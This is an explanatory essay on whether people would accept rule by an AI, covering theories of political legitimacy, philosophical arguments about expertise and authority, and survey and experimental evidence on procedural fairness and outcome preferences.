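# Would people accept rule by an AI? Evidence on the legitimacy of algorithmic authority

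## What legitimacy means and how researchers measure it

Political legitimacy is the rightfulness of a ruler, or of a decision that binds people. For most of its history the subject concerned kings, parliaments, judges and officials, but it now includes machines because public bodies have begun using software to help make decisions. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) gives the example of tax offices that use software to choose whom to audit. Whether people would accept much more than this, up to government by an artificial intelligence (AI), depends partly on what counts as acceptance.

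Suppose a woman applies for a housing benefit, and an official reads her file and turns her down. The next year she applies again, with the same income and under the same rules, and a computer program turns her down.

The benefits office has power over her both times. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, by the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. A mugger has power in this sense. The office also asserts authority, which is a claimed right to make decisions that others have a duty to follow. It expects her to treat the refusal as final unless an appeal overturns it. In the second year, the office makes this claim for the program, because the program makes no claim of its own.

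Perceived legitimacy is the belief of those governed that a ruler or decision-maker has the right to decide. An applicant might think an official's refusal was harsh but that he had the right to make it, and that a program would not have had that right. If she suspected that the official disliked her, she might instead think that only the program had the right to decide. From here on, "legitimacy" without an adjective means perceived legitimacy.

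A ruler has normative legitimacy if it actually has the right to rule, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a widely held view that a state can be a de facto authority without having this right, if it claims the right and gets enough obedience to make that claim effective. Opinion research cannot settle whether an AI would have the right to rule, because a population might revere a usurper or reject a ruler that has the right.

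Acquiescence means obeying from fear, habit or lack of alternatives, without believing the ruler has a right to rule. Weber wrote of people who submit out of helplessness "because there is no acceptable alternative". An applicant who is refused housing benefit is acquiescing if she drops the matter because an appeal would take eight months and no other office pays the benefit. To an observer, she looks the same as an applicant who thinks the refusal was rightful.

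### Why people believe in a ruler's right

Weber thought rulers have reason to care why people obey, even when the obedience looks the same, because custom, personal advantage and loyalty do not reliably hold a system of rule together. Every such system, he argued, therefore also tries to cultivate a belief in its legitimacy. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) argues that people who hold this belief feel obliged to comply with policies that go against their own interests or values, even when they could easily avoid the penalty. Without that belief, in his account, a liberal government either fails to get its policies followed or turns into a police state.

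Scharpf points out that the more a policy takes from people, the more legitimacy it needs. Almost everyone accepts having to stop at a traffic light, but a program that cuts off someone's rent money takes much more from them. Public acceptance of automated traffic control is therefore poor evidence that people would accept such a program.

Weber allowed that a ruler can govern people who don't see the rule as legitimate. If the staff are loyal and the subjects helpless, the ruler doesn't even have to claim legitimacy. The ruler still needs some way to keep the staff loyal, since governing large numbers of people normally takes officials who carry out orders. An AI that could carry out its own orders would need fewer officials, though no one knows how many fewer.

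Weber classified belief in legitimacy by its grounds. Under traditional authority, people obey a chief because custom, which they hold sacred, gives him his position. Under charismatic authority, they are devoted to a person, such as a prophet or a war leader, whom they credit with exceptional powers or an exemplary character. Under legal authority, which Weber also called rational, they believe in the legality of a body of rules and in the right of officeholders under those rules to give commands.

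The benefits office relies on legal authority. Weber explains that people who obey an official owe their obedience to an "impersonal order" of rules rather than to the official personally, and only within the limits of the office. They can also take a complaint to a higher office. If the applicant thinks this way, replacing the official with a program should not trouble her much, as long as the law allows the program and somebody still hears appeals. Whether applicants do think this way is an empirical question.

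Weber does not include competence among his grounds for legitimacy. Engel interprets the rational ground as government that solves real social problems, but Weber himself wrote of legality. Results matter in his scheme mainly for charismatic authority, and mostly because failure can undermine it. A leader who goes too long without benefiting his followers is likely to lose his authority over them. Weber wrote that in China a drought or flood could force the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate.

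The political theorist David Beetham objected that believing a power relationship is legitimate is not enough to make it so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his argument, the relationship must be justifiable in terms of people's beliefs. Our applicant, for example, may say that she trusts the program but also hold that nobody should withhold public money without answering to voters. A questionnaire that asked only about trust would not reveal this conflict.

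### Participation, process and results

Much of the research on AI in government uses a different set of terms, which came from debates about the European Union. Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say in decisions ("government by the people"), from output legitimacy, which comes from good results ("government for the people"). Scholars of political regimes often call output legitimacy performance legitimacy. Vivien Schmidt argued in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* that this distinction left out what happens in the "black box" between input and output. She added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair, open and accountable process.

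For the applicant, input is her vote for the parliament that wrote the housing rules and any consultation she could have joined. Throughput is whether anyone heard her side, gave her reasons and would answer for a mistake. Output is whether housing money reaches the people who need it. A competent AI ruler would be strong on output, and its designers could give it open procedures. Input would be harder, because the ruler would make the final decisions however often it consulted people.

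Much therefore depends on whether good results can make up for a lack of participation. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, describe a common assumption in the literature that they can, because input and output trade off. They argue that throughput works differently, since a good process cannot make up for bad results or a lack of participation, but a bad process can discredit both results and participation. Scharpf is more cautious about the trade-off between input and output. Even if some trade-off exists, he denies that strong performance on one dimension can fully make up for what is missing on another. These scholars are mostly setting standards for judging governments, and ordinary people may well weigh results against participation differently.

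The political scientist David Easton distinguished between specific and diffuse support. Specific support is approval of what current office-holders do. Diffuse support is a more lasting attachment to the political system itself, and it can survive decisions that people dislike. In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, written soon after the Watergate scandal, Easton (1975) asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of particular presidents to distrust of all presidents. He remarked that such a shift can be traumatic for a political system, even though the difference in wording is small.

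The distinction matters for AI rule because someone whose claim a program approves may be delighted with the program but feel no attachment to government by program. Her support will last about as long as the approvals do. Every ruler eventually has to refuse people things, and an AI ruler's standing would then depend on diffuse support, which good individual decisions may or may not build.

### Degrees of machine authority

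"Decided by an algorithm" can describe anything from software giving an official a suggestion to software writing the law. Four levels of algorithmic involvement cover most of this range.

| Step | What the machine does | Who has the last word | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Supplies information or a forecast | An official, who may ignore it | The program flags files that may contain errors |
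| Hybrid decision | Proposes a decision | A human, who approves it or chooses among proposals | The program recommends refusal and an official signs |
| Full delegation in applying rules | Decides individual cases | The machine on each case, people on the rules | The program refuses and no official approves the refusal |
| Full delegation in making rules | Writes the rules | The machine | An AI sets who qualifies and for how much |

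The most important distinction here is between applying rules and making them, which Engel also treats as basic. Parliament still controls housing policy when a program refuses claims under an act of parliament, but it loses that control once an AI decides what the rules are.

An AI ruler is an AI system with the final say over the rules a population lives under. An AI could make rules without being a ruler, much as central banks make policy without facing election. Scharpf notes that legislation generally sets the purposes of such bodies, and that an ordinary law could end their independence if their policies kept conflicting with what political majorities wanted. Lawmakers could likewise take back the powers of an AI that set benefit rates under that kind of mandate.

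Real arrangements will not always fit on one step. If an official signed every recommendation without reading it, the decisions would be hybrid in name only. Engel raises the possibility that AI could let legislators write far more specific rules than they can now, which would shift power from the officials who apply the rules to whoever drafts them.

Most studies concern the lower steps. Advice, hybrid decisions and programs that decide single cases already exist, so researchers can observe them or stage something close to them. Engel considers it unlikely that anyone will fully automate the making of rules. Nobody has yet lived under an AI ruler, so researchers studying the top step have to ask people to imagine it, look for human governments that resemble it in some respect, or extrapolate from the lower steps. Extrapolation is risky because a person who lets a program apply the housing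 rules may do so because people wrote those rules and can change them.

### What studies measure

Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they use indirect measures. They ask people how far they trust a decision-maker, how fair a decision or procedure was, and whether they accept the outcome. Some instead record compliance, meaning whether people pay, repay or turn up as told, and count protest, from complaints and appeals to street demonstrations. Scharpf describes legitimacy in terms of people refraining from noncompliance, civil disobedience and violent protest.

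An online experiment on who should divide up the European Union's budget used typical survey wording. Participants read a description of how the decision was made, then rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. One item for input legitimacy was "People like me could influence the decision-making process". For throughput legitimacy, participants judged whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Items for output legitimacy included "I accept the decision" and "I agree with the decision".

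Those last two statements differ more than they seem to. On Scharpf's account, legitimacy matters when people go along with a decision they dislike, and someone's agreement with a decision doesn't show whether they would do that. Questions about competence are also hard to interpret. Easton discusses researchers who measured lasting support for the US Supreme Court by asking how impartially and competently it carried out its responsibilities. He notes that under a rival classification, the same question measures only specific support. If an AI scored well on such a question, it would be just as unclear whether people had given it lasting support or only specific support.

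Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, offer a model that arranges several of these measures as causes and effects. A government that people find trustworthy and procedural justice both lead to a felt obligation to obey, which they call value-based legitimacy. This obligation leads to actual compliance, or behavioural legitimacy. (Procedural justice is the theory that people accept decisions because they were treated fairly, even when they lose.) If the model is right, a poll about trust in AI measures one of the causes of legitimacy, but legitimacy may not follow, just as people trust weather forecasts without feeling any duty to obey them.

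The link from belief in legitimacy to behaviour is the least well-supported part of the chain. *The Behavioral Implications of Individual Legitimacy Judgments*, which reports three experiments with real incentives, says that earlier work mostly neglected behaviour or studied it in hypothetical settings. *From Judgment to Action* (2026) similarly argues that research treating legitimacy as a perception has assumed that people act on their judgements. Even for the police, a much-studied authority, the review *Research on police legitimacy* describes the evidence connecting attitudes to behaviour as weak.

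These measures can give different results for ordinary reasons. Answering a survey takes almost no effort, while an appeal takes time and a protest may require much greater sacrifice. People may cheat on a tax they think is rightful, or pay one they think is outrageous because the penalty is worse. Easton noted that compliance with legislatures shows approval only where coercion is absent. People also differ in what they suppose their neighbours think, and someone with private doubts may go along because everybody else seems to. In these studies, "propriety" is a person's own approval of an arrangement, and "validity" is the belief that others generally accept it.

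Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem by giving people's choices financial consequences. In one that Engel describes, participants earned money at a tedious task, owed 30% of it in tax, and could spend some of their earnings to gain more influence over which organisation received the tax. The researchers could then measure how much people would pay for influence and whether they paid the tax they owed. However, the sums in such experiments are small, and participants live under the rules only until the session ends.

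Engel expects that AI could make enforcement nearly perfect, for instance by allowing people to do an activity only after they prove they have complied with the rules. Disobedience would then be almost impossible, so researchers could infer almost nothing from high compliance about whether people believe the authority is legitimate. The housing applicant is already close to this position. When the program denies her payment, she has no order to defy, so researchers can only measure whether she appeals or complains.

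## Philosophical arguments on whether competence gives a right to rule

The housing applicant could sincerely accept the program's refusal and still be mistaken, because the program might have had no right to decide her case. Philosophers since Plato have argued about whether knowing best gives anyone the right to rule, which is a question of normative legitimacy. Their arguments offer reasons people could have for accepting or rejecting an AI ruler, though we can't predict from them what a population will believe. Several of those reasons apply equally to human rulers.

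Political philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable epistocracy. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) gives an influential argument for it in four steps. With an AI in place of the knowledgeable elite, it runs:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. The AI knows these answers, and people mostly do not.
3. If political questions have true answers, whoever knows them should rule.
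4. Therefore the AI should rule.

The philosophical dispute is about the first and third steps. The second is a claim about technology, which we can grant here by supposing that an AI makes better decisions than any human government.

König and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, dispute the first step because they doubt that "better" has an agreed meaning in politics. A lender can train a program on past loans because it knows which borrowers repaid, but nobody has a comparable record of which abortion laws were right. They conclude that programs can help choose the means to goals that people have already set, but should not set the goals. A panel of professors would face the same difficulty. The difficulty is smaller where nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as less crime. Even there, König and Wenzelburger warn, predictive policing might reduce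 crime but harm civil liberties in ways that are hard to quantify. But almost anyone would agree that an AI that reduced both crime and police intrusion had done better, and its supporters would then need to establish only the third step.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended something close to that step. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asked how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority earns its position by helping people do what they already have reason to do.

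The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) divides the account into three claims, which a fishing town with a shrinking stock can illustrate. The first is that orders should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. Each fisher already has reason to leave enough fish to breed. The second, the "normal justification thesis", is that someone has authority over another person when that person would probably follow those reasons better by treating the orders as binding than by relying on their own judgement. An AI that set a catch limit for each boat would pass this test if its limits kept the stock alive and the fishers' own guesses did not. The third is that an order replaces the fisher's own weighing of the reasons. A fisher who recalculated every morning, and took more whenever the limit looked too cautious, would lose most of the benefit of the AI's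 better judgement.

Raz thought the ability to coordinate people was a major, perhaps the main, source of political authority. A fisher may understand the bay better than the AI does and still not know how much the other boats will take.

These claims don't require the authority to be human. Raz's account is therefore probably the best philosophical case for obeying an AI, but it supports less authority than an AI ruler would need. Authority of this kind covers only particular people and particular subjects. The AI might have authority over catch limits but not over what children learn at school. Raz doubted that even ordinary states have the sweeping authority they claim. Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, defends a similar arrangement. Under it, institutions with expertise in a non-political field would make decisions when that field becomes politically important,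 so an AI with such a mandate would be more like a central bank than a ruler.

Raz's independence condition further limits an AI's authority. He held that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a team of government psychologists could direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would choose, yet it is better for him to choose his own. The same would be true of an AI that knew him perfectly, because the condition protects his choice whether or not he chooses well.

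If a people's choice of its laws is like Alf's choice of friends, an AI has no authority over the very matters that a ruler decides. A supporter of AI rule can answer that no voter chooses a law the way Alf chooses a friend, since millions of others vote too and she often loses. Extending the condition from one man's private life to a whole electorate would take a further argument.

People also need some way to tell that an authority is good at its job. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* uses the requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate to criticise Raz's theory. A fisher can compare the AI's fishing limits with the next few seasons' catches, but she cannot check a pension reform that way because its effects take forty years to appear. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* raises a related difficulty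 for epistocracy. Deferring to an expert helps only if it is easier than working out the answer oneself, and in a divided society different citizens may have reason to defer to different experts. Both problems also arise with human experts, and an AI might have an advantage because people could test the same system on thousands of past cases before agreeing to obey it.

Critics object that Raz's test can also give authority to the wrong rulers. The philosopher Thomas Christiano imagines that the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he would run it worse than any other candidate. He can best slow production by taking the job and following their orders, so the test seems to give the Nazis authority over him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nathan Adams amends the test by also requiring an authority to be trustworthy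 and to recognise the responsibility that comes with giving orders. Requiring that recognition could exclude any AI, if machines can only behave as though they recognised a responsibility.

Raz also considered critics who think political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, which might come from consent or from membership of a community. People could consent to rule by an AI. It is more doubtful whether an AI could belong to their community, but the same objection would exclude a foreign governor.

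### Why being right might not be enough

A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something, but it doesn't put the doctor in charge of her. David Estlund, an American political philosopher, thinks the argument for epistocracy overlooks this distinction. He doesn't dispute the argument's first two steps, but he rejects the third, from expertise to authority, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". He asked the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan.

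Estlund wrote in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that there can be legitimate bosses, but that "because I know best" is not enough to justify being one. In his view, expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, not counting the views of people who are crazy or vicious.

His argument against rule by experts then needs only one more premise, that for any group of supposed experts, some reasonable citizen could doubt that they know best. She might suspect, for instance, that educated people share undetected biases. The group's expertise therefore does not justify its authority, even if the group does know best and nobody has yet voiced the doubt.

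Estlund's objection applies to an AI ruler much as it applies to economists, because a reasonable citizen could doubt the AI too. She might suspect that the company that trained it had built its own politics into it, or that it understood economic growth but not what growth is for. A long record of accurate forecasts could remove doubts about its forecasting. It would do less to remove doubts about its values, because a Catholic and an atheist who agree on the effects of a divorce law may still disagree about whether to pass it.

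Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too, often without knowing better. He argued that when a panel of economists blocks a tariff, it is mainly stopping the majority from bossing consumers. He added in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us".

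Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy, because reasonable people also doubt the wisdom of majorities. If he is right, the acceptability requirement gives no reason to prefer a parliament to an AI. Estlund's defence is that majority rule needs less justification, because it does not require anyone to accept that some citizens are better judges than others. Rule by an AI would require people to accept that a machine judges better than all of them, but it would not require ranking any citizen above another.

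The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that incompetence takes away the right to rule, a position Caplan discusses in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan can therefore agree that competence gives nobody that right, while concluding that uninformed and irrational voters should not have the vote. His reasoning could disqualify human rulers without giving an AI the right to rule, although the AI might be the only candidate left if every human failed. But incompetence means falling below some standard, and a government can be much worse than an AI and still meet it, just as a driver can keep a licence when better drivers exist.

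### Whether an AI ruler would make people inferiors

Christiano's own argument against rule by the wise starts from disagreement. People who live together need common laws, but they disagree about what justice requires, and nobody can get everything they want without someone else losing. A vote gives each of them an equal say. Someone who defies the result puts their own judgement above their neighbours' and so treats them as less than equals. Christiano adds that people should be able to see that their society treats them as equals. Giving each person one vote makes this visible in a way that a policy can't, because people disagree about which policies treat them equally.

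In *Rule over None II* (2014), Niko Kolodny is more concerned with social standing. A slave with a kind master is still the master's inferior, and unequal political power can create a milder form of the same relationship. Kolodny argues that democracy avoids this by giving citizens an equal opportunity to influence decisions, so that no individual stands above another. Estlund similarly objects that under epistocracy some people would be "formally and permanently subjected to the rule of certain others" (quoted in Landa and Pevnick 2019).

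These complaints are about rule by other people, and an AI may not be a person, so on Kolodny's argument being non-human could count in its favour. Sailors have to plan their lives around the tide, but they are not its inferiors. If an AI ruled, and no human had more influence over it than any other, citizens would have equal standing with one another, perhaps more fully than they do now, since members of parliament have more power than the people who elect them. Landa and Pevnick doubt that representative democracy escapes Estlund's complaint.

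Somebody would have to build the AI, though, and somebody could probably retrain it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The head of the company that owns it can influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers which understanding of fairness to use. If a few people could steer an AI ruler in this way, everyone else would be subject to them.

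An AI ruler would also differ from the tide because it would give orders and punish people who disobeyed. The more it resembled a person, the more reason people would have to regard themselves as its inferiors. Adams's repair to Raz's theory requires a ruler that can take responsibility for its orders, but escaping Kolodny's objection requires a ruler too unlike a person to be anyone's superior. It is hard to see how one system could meet both requirements.

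Christiano's argument is harder to answer because it applies to any kind of ruler. Under an AI, citizens would be equal only in having no say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the view of the political philosopher Anna Stilz, who holds that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their judgements and priorities. Without this, she argues, large parts of life can come to seem hostile and beyond their grasp. An AI might follow people's priorities closely by constantly asking about them, but, like a panel of human experts, it would still be free to disregard the answers.

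The best reply to the egalitarians is that competent rule could do enough good to outweigh the loss of an equal say. Richard Arneson and Steven Wall have questioned why publicly visible equality should come before other kinds of justice. If an AI's health policy saved a hundred thousand children a year whom an elected government would have let die, the loss of an equal say seems a weak reason to return to elected government. Christiano answers that people have a fundamental interest in being able to see that their society is just. This is persuasive when the experts offer slightly better policy, but much less so when the gains are enormous.

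### Opacity and the duty to explain

An AI might decide well for reasons that no citizen could follow. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, builds an objection on this possibility. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He sets aside the case of computers that seize power, but his argument applies at least as strongly to an AI ruler:

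1. A public decision procedure is normatively legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms makes it harder for them to do either.
3. Therefore growing reliance on algorithms threatens normative legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is free shelf space. The workers know that the system exists for efficiency, but they cannot find anything without its directions. He thinks this general knowledge is not enough when the state uses its power over people. If a program picks out suspected tax evaders, citizens should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though they need not understand every detail. He also doesn't think human review would solve the problem, because either the reviewers can't follow the program or only a few specialists can, who then become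 an epistocracy.

Much of this already applies to human government. Few citizens can follow a central bank's models, and United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* observes that opacity has always been a feature of governance. Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts, but he doesn't think the practice is worth preserving if they could overcome it. His only worry specific to machines is that algorithms may become too complicated even for specialists. He also concedes a trade-off, since algorithms may get better results and might avoid some human prejudices.

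In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that Danaher oversimplifies the problem. On his account, opacity undermines a government's legitimacy when it leads the government to breach its obligations to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have these obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need new arguments, which is not an endorsement of algocracy. One could also argue the opposite, that if an AI ruler could not owe anyone an explanation, as a minister does, that would be a reason not to give it power.

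Lazar avoids some of this difficulty because he places the duty to explain on whoever uses computer systems to exercise power. He argues that good results are not enough to justify power, and that those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and be authorised by the people they govern. People cannot enforce limits on power, or know what they have authorised, unless they can find out how the powerful make decisions. The powerful therefore owe explanations, mainly to the political community as a whole. In Lazar's example, a town appoints a thousand litter constables by a secret lottery and keeps no record of who they are. None of them can prove the appointment to a passer-by, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give them any authority.

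An AI might satisfy much of this. Lazar wants a reasonably competent citizen to be able to establish such things as which rules the system applied, what evidence it used and who authorised it, and he thinks explanations of this kind are already technically possible. He does not require a complete account of a machine's inner workings, nor does he require human officials to reveal their private motives.

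Authorisation is a bigger obstacle, because on this account people can withdraw it. An AI that people could dismiss would not fully rule, since they would still have the final say. If they could not dismiss it, it would lose its authorisation as soon as they changed their minds, as would a human dictator.

Supporters of AI rule may answer that accuracy matters more than explanation, just as a patient would rather have a drug that works for unknown reasons than a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that trials can show the drug works and patients have reason to trust doctors whose interests match their own, whereas political power often lacks both safeguards. An AI with a long record that outsiders had checked would be more like the drug, but Lazar would still object because he believes people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. Anyone who thinks competence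 is enough will reject that premise. Lazar does accept that a sufficiently important goal can sometimes outweigh the lack of authorisation.

### Acceptance that the ruler produces

If a ruler needs people's acceptance, it matters how the ruler gets it. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in the essay *Realism and Moralism in Political Theory* that a state must offer a justification of its power to each person it rules, because successful force does not justify itself. Under what he called the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of the justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

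If a regime runs every school and newspaper and teaches that the country would collapse without it, its citizens may sincerely believe that it has the right to rule. The regime then has perceived legitimacy, but under Williams's principle their belief does not help establish that right. The same would be true of an AI ruler that taught people to approve of it, though it might be more persuasive than any propaganda ministry.

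Every government shapes the people who judge it. Democratic states, too, run schools where pupils learn to admire democracy. If beliefs formed under a government never counted, no government could claim anyone's acceptance. Williams's test was roughly whether people would give up the belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. Someone who grew up admiring democracy can find out where the admiration came from, read democracy's critics and still admire it. The test is much harder to apply when the ruler controls what people can find out.

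If an AI governed well, people's reasons for approving of it would matter more than how much they approved. Suppose people accepted the AI because infant deaths fell by half under its rule. The AI's power would have helped produce their acceptance, but learning this would give them no reason to change their minds. However, if the AI were the only source of figures on infant deaths, they could not tell whether they accepted the AI because of its results or only because of its account of them. A vote before the AI took power would avoid part of this problem, but only for the generation that voted.

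## Surveys and experiments on results and procedure in human government

Since the 1980s, researchers have studied whether people care more about the results human authorities produce or about how those authorities make decisions, and researchers still disagree.

### Fair treatment by police and courts

The American psychologist Tom Tyler made the best-known case for procedure in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, describes the study behind it. Tyler interviewed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in the spring of 1984, then interviewed 804 of them again a year later to check whether an encounter with the police or the courts had changed their views. In the first round, 652 people had had an encounter in which they had something at stake, as had 291 in the second.

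Tyler concluded that people obey the law mainly because of their own moral standards and because they think the authorities have the right to demand obedience, and less because they fear punishment. Their belief in that right depended heavily on whether police and judges had followed fair procedures, and a procedure seemed fair largely when people had a chance to tell their side. On this theory of procedural justice, a driver fined by an officer who listened to her may respect the police more than a driver who was let off by a rude officer.

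If Tyler is right, a government that treats people fairly can keep their support through hard times. Hamilton suspected this has limits. Revolutionary leaders mostly complain about how goods are distributed, and citizens who are short of food may not be satisfied with a fair hearing. She also warned that the analyses of the repeat interviews, which had the smallest samples, most needed replication.

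The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep raise a more basic objection in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020). People who think the police treat them fairly also tend to see the police as legitimate and to say that they obey the law, but Nagin and Telep find no good evidence that fair treatment causes either. Trinkner et al. (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, explain that the causation could run the other way, since someone who already respects the police may judge a traffic stop to be fair for that reason. Nagin and Telep add that people form their view of the police over a lifetime, from family, neighbourhood and history, so one courteous officer is unlikely to change it much.

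A large randomised trial gives them some support. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, picked 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Officers who had taken a 40-hour course in fair treatment patrolled a random half of them. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course scored the trained officers 0.39 standard deviations higher on fairness. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets was 14% lower than it would otherwise have been.

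Residents of those streets became less likely than other residents to say that the police harassed people, but their belief in the legitimacy of the police hardly changed. Perceived legitimacy differed between the two groups of streets by about 0.11 standard deviations, in opposite directions for the local and the citywide police, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Untrained officers still did about half of the policing on these streets, which may have hidden an effect. Still, the result counts somewhat against both sides of the argument, because these residents got fairer treatment and less crime but did not see the police as noticeably more legitimate within nine months.

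Other experiments support Tyler. In a thesis based on a Scottish policing trial and several online experiments, Posch concluded that procedural justice is central to police legitimacy. In *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, about 300 people judged how the police had treated somebody else. Their average rating of police legitimacy was 3.28 after fair treatment and 2.80 after unfair treatment. People's opinions of police in a story are probably easier to shift than their opinions of police they have known all their lives. An AI ruler would have no such history at first, so its early treatment of people might affect their opinion of it more than a police force's treatment of people affects opinions of the police now.

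### Getting the decision one wanted

Unlike a traffic stop, which concerns one person, a ruler's policies bind everybody at once. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, studied policies in 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high-school students, and then in another with a national sample of 1,001 adults.

In 18 of the 27 experiments, participants imagined a decision that would affect them, such as whether their municipality should ban religious symbols in schools. They first said what they wanted. The researchers then told them what the decision was and who had made it, picking the decision-maker at random from options such as expert administrators or voters in a referendum. The other nine experiments used real money. School classes received about $290 each, which could go to Doctors Without Borders or pay for a class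 party, and the researchers varied how the class reached its decision. All participants then rated how willing they were to accept and comply with the result.

The table gives some of the results, with willingness to accept on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Decision | Participants | Procedures compared | Effect of procedure | Effect of getting the wanted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious symbols (imagined) | 312 travellers | Referendum or experts | 0.10 | 0.40 |
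| Religious symbols (imagined) | 299 travellers | Referendum or elected politicians | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Class money (real) | 202 students | Direct vote or experts | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Class money (real) | 118 students | Experts, with or without a class discussion first | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Local ban on begging (imagined) | 1,001 adults | Referendum or elected politicians | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Only one procedural effect in the table, the 0.10, is distinguishable from zero. The 0.42 in the last row equals about two and a half points on the original seven-point survey question.

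Esaiasson and colleagues thought referendums were the procedure most likely to make a difference, because they expected people to like referendums most. When they compared experts with elected politicians, it rarely mattered to participants which had made the decision. In two further experiments, students were about as willing to accept a decision from representatives chosen by lottery as from elected ones.

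In every experiment, people who thought the process was fair were more willing to accept the decision, which is consistent with Tyler's findings. But in 25 of the 27, people also rated the process as fairer when they got the outcome they wanted. So when a survey finds that people who feel fairly treated accept decisions, some of them feel that way because they won. A government has much less control over whether the losers consider its procedures fair than over the procedures themselves.

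When students only imagined the choice between charity and a party, getting their way raised acceptance by 0.51 in one experiment and 0.53 in another. With real money, the effect ranged from 0.11 to 0.36. People may overestimate how much they will mind losing, or losing to classmates may be easier after a discussion. Either way, studies of imagined decisions, which are also common in research on AI in government, may exaggerate how strongly losers would object.

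In these experiments, "outcome" means the decision a participant preferred, whether for selfish or principled reasons. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (Alam and Rai, 2025) studied principled preferences. In one of its five experiments, 608 people read about a man whom the police punished for protesting against either government corruption or laws banning animal cruelty. His punishment was a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service. The police had a reputation either for fairness or for corruption and bias.

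Participants rated the police 1.1 points lower on a seven-point legitimacy scale when the man had protested against corruption. A bad reputation lowered the rating by only 0.6 points. The cause of the protest also changed participants' willingness to obey the police in future by about half a point, while the reputation had no effect on it. Alam and Rai found a similar drop in legitimacy in a version where the man handed out fliers for or against littering without a permit, so the effect probably isn't only a reaction to the police punishing a critic of corruption, which could look like an abuse of power in itself. However, participants only read about the reputation of the police, and unfair treatment might matter much more to somebody who experienced it.

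### Paying for a say

Real politics makes it hard to tell why people value a vote. A woman whose party wins an election gets both a say and policies she likes. Either could explain why she pays her taxes, and so could fear of an audit. Engel adds that a voter can't be sure whether she has any influence.

A laboratory experiment can separate these motives. *Outcomes or participation?* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023) describes the tax experiment in which people could pay for influence. The 98 participants, nearly all students, took part at Trento University in Italy. Each could earn 100 tokens and owed 30 of them in tax. The researchers promised no audits or penalties, which removed fear of punishment as a reason to pay.

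The tax would go to one or more of ten public bodies, including the Red Cross, the local hospital, the army and the tax authority. Participants marked the ones they were content to fund, so the researchers knew how much each person approved of the possible results. By default, the recipient was picked at random. Participants could bid to replace this with a system that counted their preferences. One system gave everything to the most popular body, another divided the money among the top three, and a third shared it in proportion to support.

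People bid between 4 and 5 tokens on average to have a say. They bid about 1.4 tokens more for each body they approved of among those they expected to be popular. For someone who approved of none of these, the predicted bid was about 1 token, which was not distinguishable from zero. Most participants, then, wanted influence because they expected it to send the money where they wanted it to go.

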